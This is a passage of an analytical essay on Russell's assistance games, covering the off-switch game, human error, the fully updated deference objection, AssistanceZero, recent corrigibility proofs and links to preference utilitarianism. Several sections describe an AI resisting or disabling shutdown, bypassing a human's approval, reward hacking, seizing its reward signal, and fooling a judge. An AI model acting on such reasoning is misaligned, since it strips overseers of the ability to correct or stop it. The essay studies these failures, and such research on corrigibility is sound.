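| 2 paperclips | $0.98 | 90 paperclips | $44.10 | $45.08 |

If Harriet thought only about her own output, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent, so its output is worth $4.10 more to her.

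We can use the same arithmetic to work out when Harriet should send this signal. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), while making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is. Two staples are better only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips are better only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values, she should make one of each. A robot that expects her to play this way will read her choice correctly, so neither of them could do better by changing only their own policy.

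This result depends on the two players sharing a convention. Suppose the robot took two paperclips as a sign that Harriet wants staples, and two staples as a sign that she wants paperclips. If Harriet cared only about staples, she would do best to make two paperclips and let the robot make 90 staples. This backward code is stable too, since neither player gains by abandoning it alone. But if Harriet used the ordinary code with a robot that used the backward one, she would make two staples and get 90 worthless paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal pair of policies is the best two players can do if they coordinate perfectly beforehand, which can't be guaranteed because nobody can program the human.

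They also tested teaching in a simulation, in which a human steered a robot around a grid with some valuable areas. An expert who only maximized reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching human also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching route than after the expert one. It learned best when it expected the human to be fairly accurate, and worse when it expected random or perfect behavior.

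Russell argues that a robot can act usefully even when it is uncertain about almost everything a person wants. If Harriet tells it to fetch some coffee, the instruction is evidence that she values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have expected. Its uncertainty about her vases and carpets does no harm as long as it leaves them alone, which is usually wise because people have already arranged the world roughly to suit themselves. This approach is sensible for household errands but less helpful for large changes, such as redesigning a city's transport system, because almost any plan disturbs things that people may care about.

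### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to the robot that disables its switch. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human can tell whether U is positive, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

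For the robot, acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational human lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, and waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better than both whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative.

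In Russell's example from *Human Compatible*, a robot assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. It thinks the hotel's value to her, U, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes entirely from avoiding bookings she would not have wanted.

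The result depends on Harriet's presses reflecting what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random 40 percent of the time, a press would give the robot no information about U. Waiting would be worth only 6, and the robot would do better to book at once. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried adjusting the robot's utility function to make it accept shutdown, but at best this made the robot indifferent between keeping its switch and disabling it. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch, because a press from Harriet gives it useful information.

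A designer could reward a machine for switching off when told to, but would have to get the size of the reward right, so that the machine neither resists the off button nor tries to get somebody to press it. The off-switch game is attractive because the machine's uncertainty about people's preferences gives it a reason to accept correction without a special reward.

### When people make mistakes

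The proof assumes that the human always answers correctly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always assume this. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child is unlikely to judge well.

They model a more ordinary person as someone who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

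σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot gains by waiting when it is very uncertain and her decisions follow her interests closely, but not when it is confident and she often overrules it for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

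*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses a simpler kind of error to show how little error can be enough to stop the robot from deferring. Suppose the robot gets the wrong answer from Harriet with some fixed probability, perhaps because it mishears her or she is deceiving herself. The table compares the original robot with one that is 90 percent confident that she will like the hotel.

| Robot's range for U | Booking at once | Asking, no errors | Asking, 5% errors | Asking stops paying at |
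|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | about 31% errors |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.45 | about 1.2% errors |

The original robot should keep asking Harriet even if she is wrong more than a quarter of the time, but the more confident one should stop if she is wrong about one time in eighty. Neth points out that a still more confident robot should stop asking her at any error rate above zero.

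The confident robot might still listen to Harriet, since at an error rate of 2 percent it loses nothing by hearing her answer as long as it can ignore it. But if she says no, it would still expect the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her and would book it anyway. Deferring to her therefore differs from gathering free information, because a robot that defers also gives up the option of overruling her.

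One reply is that a robot in this position is right not to defer. If its probabilities are sound and Harriet does make such mistakes, booking serves her better on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and tell designers to represent the real uncertainty as accurately as they can, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. They also found that making a robot more uncertain to secure deference reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

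Neth answers that this brings back the problem the off switch was supposed to solve. Russell wants machines to defer because nobody can specify the right objective in advance, but specifying the right prior over objectives is presumably just as hard. The objection seems correct about the guarantee but is less damaging to the design, since a broad prior leaves much room for error, as the first row of the table shows. Designers might find it easier to make a robot suitably unsure than to tell it exactly what people want. They would still need evidence that they had succeeded, and the first sign of failure might be an irreversible mistake.

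Neth also questions two assumptions about how the robot decides. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory of rational choice allows, may refuse free information because the information could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update its probabilities correctly may also sometimes have reason to refuse, and exact updating takes too much computation in general. These are gaps in the proof, but they seem less pressing than human error, which every robot will have to deal with.

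### When the robot has information the human lacks

A human can also make a perfectly rational decision on poor information. Suppose an assistant wants to install a software update for Harriet, and has either the new version or the old one. The new version works on both types of computer and is worth 5 to her. The old version is worth 5 on one type and −10 on the other, where it deletes files. Only the assistant can see which version it has, only Harriet knows which type of computer she uses, and all four combinations are equally likely.

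If the assistant always asks, Harriet approves when she has the safe computer and refuses when she has the other one, since an even chance of 5 or −10 is a bad bet. The average result is 2.5. If the assistant installs the new version without asking and asks only about the old one, the average is 3.75, which is as good as if both of them had all the information. So the assistant has a reason to bypass Harriet even though she makes no mistakes and they both want the same thing.

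This is easy to fix if the assistant can tell Harriet which version it has, because always asking is then worth 3.75 too. A machine may not be able to explain itself this way when its reasons involve more data than a person could read, or when the person can't check what it says. The original off-switch paper left the study of uncertainty about the robot's plans to later work, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies the case where the players see different things.

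Harriet might also know something crucial that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this makes an off switch useful even when the robot has her utility function exactly right, because it could still choose something she knows to be disastrous.

### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to the program, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what happens after the robot has learned a great deal. They argue that a robot that values the off switch as a source of information would do even better by resisting shutdown, learning whatever it can in other ways, and then acting on what it has learned.

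In the hotel example, if Harriet gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, asking her is worth 15.4. If the robot could instead disable its switch, learn her true preferences from her diary, and then book or not as appropriate, that would be worth 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized the danger in 2016, when they described an important limitation of their model: the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch.

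If the robot's prior is sound, this may not be so bad, because the diary does lead to better bookings. The danger is a robot that will learn the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that has somehow concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and has only the color left to learn. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favorite color, and once they answer red, it no longer needs anything from them.

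In a short exchange with Yudkowsky, also published on the blog, Russell said that the AI in this story is certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. An AI with a broad prior would instead act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that "keep observing" is itself an action in the off-switch game. If people might object to it, for instance because the robot is blocking the train tracks, the robot has a reason to let them decide. He saw no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

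Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. The robot can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule we can currently write down would settle on an average far from what humans value. Finding the right rule would give us a machine that does what we want, but if we had made a mistake in the rule, the machine still wouldn't let us correct it.

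The blog's author identified the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and it means Russell and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions. Russell describes a robot whose prior includes the truth and whose evidence can reveal it. As that robot becomes more certain, it has less reason to defer, but people also have less to correct. Yudkowsky asks what protects people if the designers got the prior wrong, and the theorem offers no protection in that case. If the robot's prior gives no probability to U being negative, asking and acting are worth exactly the same to it, and any chance of human error makes acting better.

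Russell's final point was that a small mistake might not matter. If the robot maximizes a function that is 0.1 percent off, and people still get 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, they would probably do much better than they could without help. This is true if we measure the mistake by its consequences, but an objective that looks almost right on paper can still lead to disaster, as Midas's wish did. Russell's earlier slides, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, list as a research topic what safety margins to use when the robot may be unaware of some dimensions of human utility. A robust answer to that question would do more to meet Yudkowsky's objection than a longer period of uncertainty.

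### An assistant that builds houses

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone knew how to give this kind of uncertainty to a modern AI trained by deep learning. Russell replied that such systems need not rely on deep learning alone. He pointed to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess by combining a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. Russell and others have since built an assistant that combines the two in a similar way.

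Solving even small assistance games is hard because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the human already has all the information. Their method also dropped the assumption that the human is rational. But later studies still used small grids and about ten or fewer possible goals.

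In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a much larger game, based on Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. A human player sees the plan of a house and starts building it. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Each correct block earns both players a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

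A standard learning algorithm did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the researchers warned that an assistant rewarded this way might learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. It then uses these predictions in a search that compares possible sequences of actions, as AlphaZero's search compares moves. The probabilities over blocks represent the robot's uncertainty about θ, and they change as the human builds.

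To train the assistant, the researchers also needed a simulated human. Simulated players that only pursued the goal predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. One had finished 99 percent of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for real people. Players trained to imitate people were too slow, finishing around 40 percent. The best simulated human combined imitation with planning and finished 75 percent. It was based on only 18 recorded sessions with five people. The table gives the main results, including those for an assistant trained to copy an expert human helper.

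| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Real players' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to copy an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when playing alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

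This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while uncertain about a complicated goal, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's doubt. It is weaker evidence about safety. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was well suited to the goals it faced. Mistakes were also easy to undo, since a misplaced block can simply be removed. Nobody tested whether the assistant would accept being switched off. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare it with a full version of the human-feedback training used for chatbots, which is hard to apply to single moves in this game.

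One proposal is to train language models with assistance games. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over several turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would be given the real task. The training would work only as well as the judge, and an assistant might learn to fool the judge instead.

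### New results on learning, correction and shutdown

AssistanceZero came with good results but no proof that it plays well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) proves a guarantee for a simpler game. In each of many rounds, the human sees her current preference and acts, and then the assistant responds to her action. The paper gives both players efficient learning methods. Over time, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If that pair would have averaged 0.8 per round, the learners are guaranteed to approach at least about 0.51.

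Learning can be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the players' average shortfall takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if they start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. No efficient method can guarantee a fraction higher than 63 percent unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are the same, which most complexity theorists doubt.

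The theorem requires strong assumptions about both players. The human has to follow a prescribed learning method, and the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A real assistant would see only signs of it, such as a smile or a complaint. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without that restriction, which matters if machines can influence what people want.

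*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) studies how a robot can misunderstand a person who is behaving sensibly. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the next block must go at the side for shape A, but could go equally well at the side or on top for shape B. The human wants A, but the robot initially assigns that a probability of only 30 percent.

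She puts a block at the side. An ordinary robot, which assumes she is ignoring it, calculates that someone who wanted A would certainly do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its probability for A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. B still has the higher probability, so the robot finishes B. Putting the block on top instead would have confirmed B. So nothing she can do will get her shape A, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

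The robot in Lazarski and Fisac's method assumes that the person is choosing her move with its reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that in a class of games where both players can work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions, one round of this reasoning lets the human convey any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. This is a different kind of control from an off switch, and in some ways a more useful one. But a person who wanted B and casually put a block at the side would now get A. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge a worry in earlier work that such robots depend more heavily on whether people are trying to teach them. They reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do.

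Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) return to the off switch in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will stay under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. A single best guess, like those standard neural networks produce, is not enough.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who cannot rank two options, like the woman choosing between law and music. If training forces her to pick one, she may pick law today and music tomorrow. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will conclude that she is irrational, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They therefore want robots to allow for gaps in people's preferences. This is a good argument against forcing people to choose in training, though a robot might do nearly as well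 by treating her changes of mind as a sign that she has no settled ranking.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter rule for shutdown. They give obeying a shutdown command lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it, just as a word beginning with A comes before one beginning with B in a dictionary, whatever letters follow. If a designer instead gave obedience a value of 1,000, a robot that expected to gain 1,001 by finishing its task would disobey. Lexical priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so no ordinary utility function can represent it.

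The proposal would make the robot's obedience independent of its opinion of the human, as critics of the off-switch game want. But it gives up some of the game's appeal, because obedience no longer follows solely from treating a press of the switch as evidence of the human's preferences. If lexical priority makes even a tiny chance of disobeying a future command outrank every other consideration, the robot might spend all its effort reducing that chance and never fetch the coffee. A designer would have to limit the rule to the robot's behavior after it receives a command.

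### From the theorems to real systems

Neth describes a dilemma. Researchers who make strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, can prove interesting results, but these may not apply to real machines. With weak assumptions, the results apply more widely but are much weaker. He leaves open whether some set of assumptions would avoid both problems. Research since 2025 has made some assumptions more realistic, but usually one or two at a time. For example, AssistanceZero works with real people but has no guarantee, and the July 2026 guarantee holds only if the human follows instructions.

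The robot in the theorems also differs from the systems that companies now build. The robot in an assistance game has explicit probabilities over human preferences and chooses the action with the highest expected value. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to this. A language model that asks clarifying questions might have something like the right uncertainty, or it might have learned that people like such questions. Before we could apply the off-switch theorem to such a model, somebody would have to show that it has a probability distribution over what people want, that the distribution includes the truth, and that the model acts on it even when it could get more done by ignoring people.

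## Is the program a form of preference utilitarianism?

The theorems about asking and deferring mostly concern one human and one machine, so proving them didn't require a rule for conflicts between people. But most real machines will affect many people. The simplest rule would be for each robot to care only about its owner. Russell illustrates the problem with this rule through a story in which Harriet finds that her anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with a secretary-general. Her robot has already arranged a computer fault to delay the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for the robot's actions wouldn't solve this, because a loyal robot would then have a reason to avoid detection rather than to behave better.

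He concludes that a machine has to take other people's preferences into account, and he looks to utilitarianism, especially the economist John Harsanyi's version, for a way to do this.

### Harsanyi's utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge acts or policies by how much good they do for everyone, in total or on average, but they have disagreed about what counts as good. Jeremy Bentham counted pleasure and pain. John Stuart Mill also began from happiness, but thought intellectual pleasures were worth far more than mere sensations. G. E. Moore wanted to maximize mental states that are valuable in themselves, such as the appreciation of beauty.

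Harsanyi rejected all of these in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He thought Bentham's view depended on outdated psychology. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and someone working on a problem may want to solve it, not just to feel as if she had. Against Moore, he objected that people plainly want things besides worthy mental states, and he could not see how anyone would prove that they shouldn't. He proposed counting the satisfaction of people's own preferences instead, and called this preference utilitarianism. It follows from his principle of preference autonomy, which holds that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

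Harsanyi counted only a person's *true* preferences, the ones they would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a clear head. Suppose a man takes a herbal remedy because he wrongly believes it will cure his infection. His *manifest* preference is for the remedy, but his true preference is for an antibiotic. The theory therefore doesn't have to satisfy every foolish want, but someone has to decide which wants are foolish. Regan (1985), in *Preferences and Promises*, asked how far Harsanyi would go, and whether he would exclude even an adult's desire for artistic achievement.

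Harsanyi combined different people's preferences by imagining someone choosing between two societies, with an equal chance of landing in any position in the chosen society. If the three positions in one society have utilities of 3, 6 and 12, and those in the other all have 6, a rational chooser would take the first, because its average utility is 7. Harsanyi counted such a choice as a moral judgment because the chooser doesn't know which position they will occupy, whereas a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is a millionaire is expressing only a personal preference. He concluded that morality requires maximizing average utility, and he supported the same conclusion with a separate proof, the aggregation theorem.

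In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls preference utilitarianism "roughly consistent" with his first principle, that the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, though this wording leaves room for a good deal of disagreement.

### Where Russell agrees with Harsanyi

Sen and Williams divide utilitarianism into three claims. Under *welfarism*, we judge outcomes only by people's welfare, or by how far they get what they prefer. Under *sum-ranking*, we add up the individual amounts. Under *consequentialism*, we choose actions by their outcomes. These claims leave open whom the theory binds. People can accept some of the claims and reject others. For example, *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows John Broome in restating Harsanyi's theorems in terms of value instead of preference, which keeps the sum but changes what is added up.

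Russell's view of what is good for a person is very close to Harsanyi's. He quotes Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy with approval, and says that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences should be. But he doesn't have to believe that satisfying a preference is always good for the person who has it. In his model of altruism, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus some fraction of Bob's. If she gives up a holiday to pay for Bob's operation, she gets the outcome she prefers but may still be worse off. A machine could help her do this without anyone having settled what is good for her.

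Russell is more tentative about adding up different people's preferences. He gives everyone equal weight only as a starting point, and the "simple utilitarian AI" he described to Gardels was an example, not a design. He also sees a practical obstacle, which he calls the Somalia problem. He imagines that Harriet comes home tired and hungry, and her robot tells her it is leaving because people in Somalia need its help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would not help anyone.

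Suppose dinner is worth 2 units of utility to Harriet and the robot's help is worth 50 to someone in Somalia. If the robot weights their preferences equally, it leaves. It stays only if Harriet's preferences count for at least 25 times as much as a stranger's. Russell suggests that the robot may need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for it. A designer who did this would no longer be weighting everyone's preferences equally. Russell also suggests that society might compensate Harriet, or that robots might coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia. These proposals come closer to preserving the utilitarian rule.

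Harsanyi dealt with a similar problem in human life. A strict utilitarian who wants to read a novel has to ask whether she could do more good by helping the poor. Harsanyi answered that people value being free to choose, and that utilitarianism should count this too. If helping would produce 10 units of utility and reading 7, but her freedom to choose is worth 4, then she may read. This answer doesn't apply to Harriet's robot, which has no desire for free time and so can do everything utilitarianism demands, even when Harriet loses out as a result.

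Russell accepts consequentialism about right action, at least for machines, but he departs from utilitarianism as most people understand it on whom the theory binds. He points out that almost all the literature is about human decisions, whereas he is concerned with machine decisions, and he thinks this makes "all the difference in the world". Humans have individual rights that may conflict with any duty to act for others. We don't expect ordinary people to die to save strangers, but Russell says we will certainly require robots to sacrifice themselves for people. His robots have no interests of their own to weigh, and his principles impose no duty on Harriet.

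This brings him closer to utilitarianism as a guide to public policy, which is how he reads Harsanyi. But Sen and Williams warn that the public version makes the political assumption that a supreme body should choose for society as a whole. A billion robots working to maximize the same total of preference satisfaction might come closer to being such a body than any government has, even if nobody intended it.

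Harsanyi did not think reason could force anyone to be moral. He believed he could prove only conditional statements, for example that if you want to serve the common interest rationally, you must follow the utilitarian rule. People can always answer that they don't want to. A machine built on Russell's first principle meets the condition because its designer gave it that goal. This makes utilitarianism easier to apply to machines than to people, but it moves the moral question to the designer, who must decide whether to build such a machine.

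Russell denies that he is trying to equip machines to resolve moral dilemmas. This is further evidence against calling him a utilitarian, because utilitarians usually claim to have an answer to every dilemma. Still, a machine that maximizes a sum will resolve dilemmas whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Can anyone coherently object to consequentialism?

Russell's main argument for consequentialism is that we build machines to bring about consequences, so we should prefer machines that bring about consequences we like. He sees little sense in building a machine that follows moral rules when the results are very bad for humanity, at least without evidence that the machine is self-aware. Rules are still useful as shortcuts. Mill observed that sailors take their almanac to sea with the calculations already done, and Russell adds that chess programs win more often when they use a catalog of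 standard openings. A consequentialist machine would also give some, but not infinite, weight to the unhappiness of people who believe it has broken a moral rule.

Russell counts more things as consequences than critics often expect. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, a robot that carried her to the summit would fail her, because she wants the challenge as well as the view. The robot might instead check her equipment, stand by in case of an accident, and accept that she is risking her life.

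Russell then makes the stronger claim that it is "incoherent" to object to consequentialism on the grounds that it would have undesirable consequences. If following the theory led to something terrible, that would just show that somebody had misapplied it.

Russell's argument succeeds against one kind of objection. If a critic and a consequentialist rank outcomes the same way, the critic can't complain that choosing the best outcome leads to a worse one. But a critic can coherently say that a particular consequentialist theory ranks outcomes badly. Someone who thinks utilities of 6, 6 and 6 are better than 3, 6 and 12 is objecting to maximizing the sum because of its consequences. Russell's argument defends consequentialism in general, but his machines would need a specific ranking.

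Other critics object to the act rather than its outcome. In a familiar case, a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Russell replies that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian wouldn't consider it. This reply works well against a known policy, but if the surgeon could do it once, in complete secrecy, four more people would be alive and nobody would feel less secure. Many people would still say that the surgeon had violated the victim's rights. Their objection doesn't depend on predicting a bad outcome, so Russell's charge of incoherence doesn't apply to it.

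Harsanyi had a better reply than Russell gives. He was a rule utilitarian, who judged an act by whether it follows the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. He also required us to assume that everyone would know the rule. A rule that allowed secret killings would therefore frighten people even if nobody discovered a particular killing.

He illustrated the difference with a vote. A thousand people want a measure to pass, 800 others will vote against it, and voting is a minor nuisance. If the thousand judge each act separately, each of them will vote only if exactly 800 of the other supporters are going to. That is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. If they choose one rule for all of them, they all vote and it passes.

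Rule utilitarianism may suit machines better than it suits people. Harsanyi had to assume that all rule utilitarians would adopt the same strategy, but a million robots running the same software actually have the same strategy, and people could find out what it is. A designer who decides whether medical robots may kill for organs is therefore setting a public policy, even if each robot acts in secret.

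Rule utilitarianism still explains rights by their usefulness, and Harsanyi allowed exceptions in extreme emergencies. Sen and Williams give an example of why this might not be enough. Mr A would rather not read a certain book, but he wants even more for Ms B not to read it. They think his wish about his own reading may matter more morally than his stronger wish about hers, because only his own reading is his business. A machine cannot determine from the strength of a person's desires which of them the person is entitled to have enforced.

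A consequentialist could count violations of rights as bad outcomes, but this helps only in some cases. Suppose a robot could prevent five murders by committing one. If murders are bad outcomes to minimize, it should commit the one. Someone who thinks of the right to life as a limit on what one may do will say that it shouldn't. A designer might well want a machine with such limits, and could have moral reasons of her own for wanting it, since she shares responsibility for what it does. We build machines for their effects, but it doesn't follow that we may build them to do anything at all for the sake of those effects.

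### Roff's argument

The utilitarianism discussed so far comes from principles that Russell chose. In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Heather Roff (2020) argues that AI researchers have adopted utilitarianism without choosing it, because of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Roff compares a program that learns to maximize its reward with a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act separately by the pleasure it will produce. Both choose actions to maximize a signal that isn't itself moral (reward or pleasure).

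She then argues that several known problems in AI safety are old objections to utilitarianism in a new form:

- A learner that ignores side effects resembles a utilitarian who tramples on other people's rights while pursuing the greatest good.
- A learner that finds an unintended way to score points, which researchers call reward hacking, resembles someone who plays a trivial game all day because it gives as much pleasure as poetry.
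- A learner that takes control of its own reward signal resembles someone who plugs into Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that provides wonderful feelings and no real life.

The parallels are helpful, but the label doesn't quite fit. An agent that maximizes its own pleasure is an egoist, and Roff notes that utilitarianism is not egoism. A reinforcement learner becomes utilitarian only if its designer makes the reward track everyone's good. The designer could instead reward it for keeping promises or for making one rich person richer. Roff also claims that utility has the same content in mathematics as in ethics, but an agent that cares nothing for anyone's welfare can have a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

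Roff does not discuss Russell by name, and her objection about pleasure largely does not apply to his view. Russell thinks the standard approach to reinforcement learning confuses the reward signal with the actual reward. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence about how well the machine is doing for the human. He compares it to a tally of "brownie points in heaven". A machine that seized control of the tally would gain no points and would lose its information about how many it had. So it has a reason to leave the signal alone, provided it treats the signal as evidence.

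Side effects are a harder case for Russell. Uncertainty about human preferences makes his machine careful, but that uncertainty would no longer protect a person once the machine became confident that harming them would please enough others.

Roff also considers machines that work out their objective by observing people, the case closest to Russell's program. She cites David Hume's point that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". A machine might learn exactly what I value, but this would not show that the machine ought to act on those values. I might be a misanthrope who secretly enjoys pinching people, and a good machine shouldn't draw up detailed plans for me to do it. Roff concludes that the machine would need a set of moral values as well as mine, and some way of deciding between them.

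Russell puts the duty to serve preferences in his first principle rather than inferring it from the fact that people have them, so he need not commit the error Hume identified. The machine also wouldn't simply help the misanthrope, since the people he pinches have preferences too, and Russell follows Harsanyi in being willing to discount the desire to hurt others. Yet that discount supports Roff's conclusion, because the machine can learn from behavior that the misanthrope enjoys pinching people, but the decision to count his enjoyment for less has to come from somewhere else.

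Her suggested remedies would move AI away from pure maximizing. Designers could add a constraint such as fairness to settle conflicts between objectives, or build machines that stop seeking reward once they have enough. Russell could adopt the constraint without giving up uncertainty about preferences, but he would have to revise his statement that realizing preferences is the machine's *only* objective.

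### What a literal implementation would need

A machine that strictly followed preference utilitarianism would have to work out which things have preferences, what those preferences are, and how to add them. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to define all of this for a cellular automaton, a simple imaginary world made of cells that change state according to fixed rules. This world contains only patterns of cells, which he calls structures, and none of them is labelled as a person.

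Oesterheld asks, for every structure *s* and every possible utility function *u*, how probable it is that maximizing *u* is the structure's goal. By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*).

The term P(*s* | *u*) is high if someone roughly rational who wanted to maximize *u* would be likely to choose this structure. The prior P(*u*) can favor simple goals over complicated ones. The structure's welfare is the average value that all the utility functions give the world's history, weighted by these probabilities. For instance, if there is an 80 percent chance that a structure's goal gives the world's history a value of 5, and a 20 percent chance that it has no real goal and values every history at 0, its welfare is 4. The total to maximize is the sum of welfare over every structure at every moment in history.

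The definition is precise, but it shows how much the phrase "everyone's preferences" leaves open. A brain and the same brain without one cell are different structures, so the sum includes both. The sum may also be infinite, or depend on the order in which we add the terms. Oesterheld also does not solve the problem of comparing different people's preferences, because doubling one agent's utility function leaves its preferences unchanged but makes them count twice as much.

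Russell avoids some of this work by deciding in advance whom the machine serves. In the Preposterous Universe interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, he said that the machine has to be designed to benefit "human beings specifically", not Antarctic krill or aliens across the galaxy. An engineer may reasonably write this restriction into a specification, but a utilitarian who thinks that all preferences matter would need an argument for it.

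The two also differ on what the machine is uncertain about. In an assistance game, the human has preferences that the machine doesn't know. Oesterheld thinks that in a purely physical world there are no true utility functions behind the structures, and that we only imagine them. On that view, the probabilities are part of the definition of welfare, and no evidence could reveal which utility function is correct.

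### How much depends on the label

Ava Thomas Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, calls Russell's approach "preference-satisfaction utilitarian" and objects, following Immanuel Kant, that it fails to respect people's capacity to choose their own ends. The label is fair for a machine that gives everyone's preferences equal weight and maximizes the total. It fits less well when there is only one person to help, because a good assistant isn't a utilitarian just for trying to find out what her employer wants. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell described the human and the machine as a coupled system, in which the machine's purpose is to help the human realize an "overall preference structure".

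It is more useful to ask which part of utilitarianism an objection concerns than to ask whether the program is a form of it. The objection that people's preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them applies even to a robot with a single owner. Objections to adding up different people's preferences apply only when a machine has to trade one person's preferences against another's, but most machines that do anything important will have to. The objection that utilitarianism asks too much of the person acting, and leaves no room for her own projects, has little force against a machine that has no projects of its own.

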